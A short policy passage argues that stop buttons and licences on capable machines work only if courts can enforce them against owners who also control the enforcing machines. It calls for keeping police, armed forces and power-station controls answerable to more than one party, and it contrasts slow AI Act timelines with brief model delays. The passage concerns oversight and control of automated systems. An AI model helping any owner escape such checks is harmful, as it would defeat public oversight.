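Licences and stop buttons could still work after machines outperform people at physical jobs, but only if people can enforce them against owners who want to ignore them. A court order to ground a fleet would have little effect if the owner also controls the machines that would enforce it. Governments would therefore need to keep the police, the armed forces and the physical controls of power stations answerable to more than one person or company. Citizens can demand this most effectively while strikes still give them leverage.

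Such protections take much longer to build than the current delays allow. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, and the Act's oversight duty for machinery will apply from August 2028, more than seven years later. By comparison, Anthropic has so far delayed its next model by six weeks.
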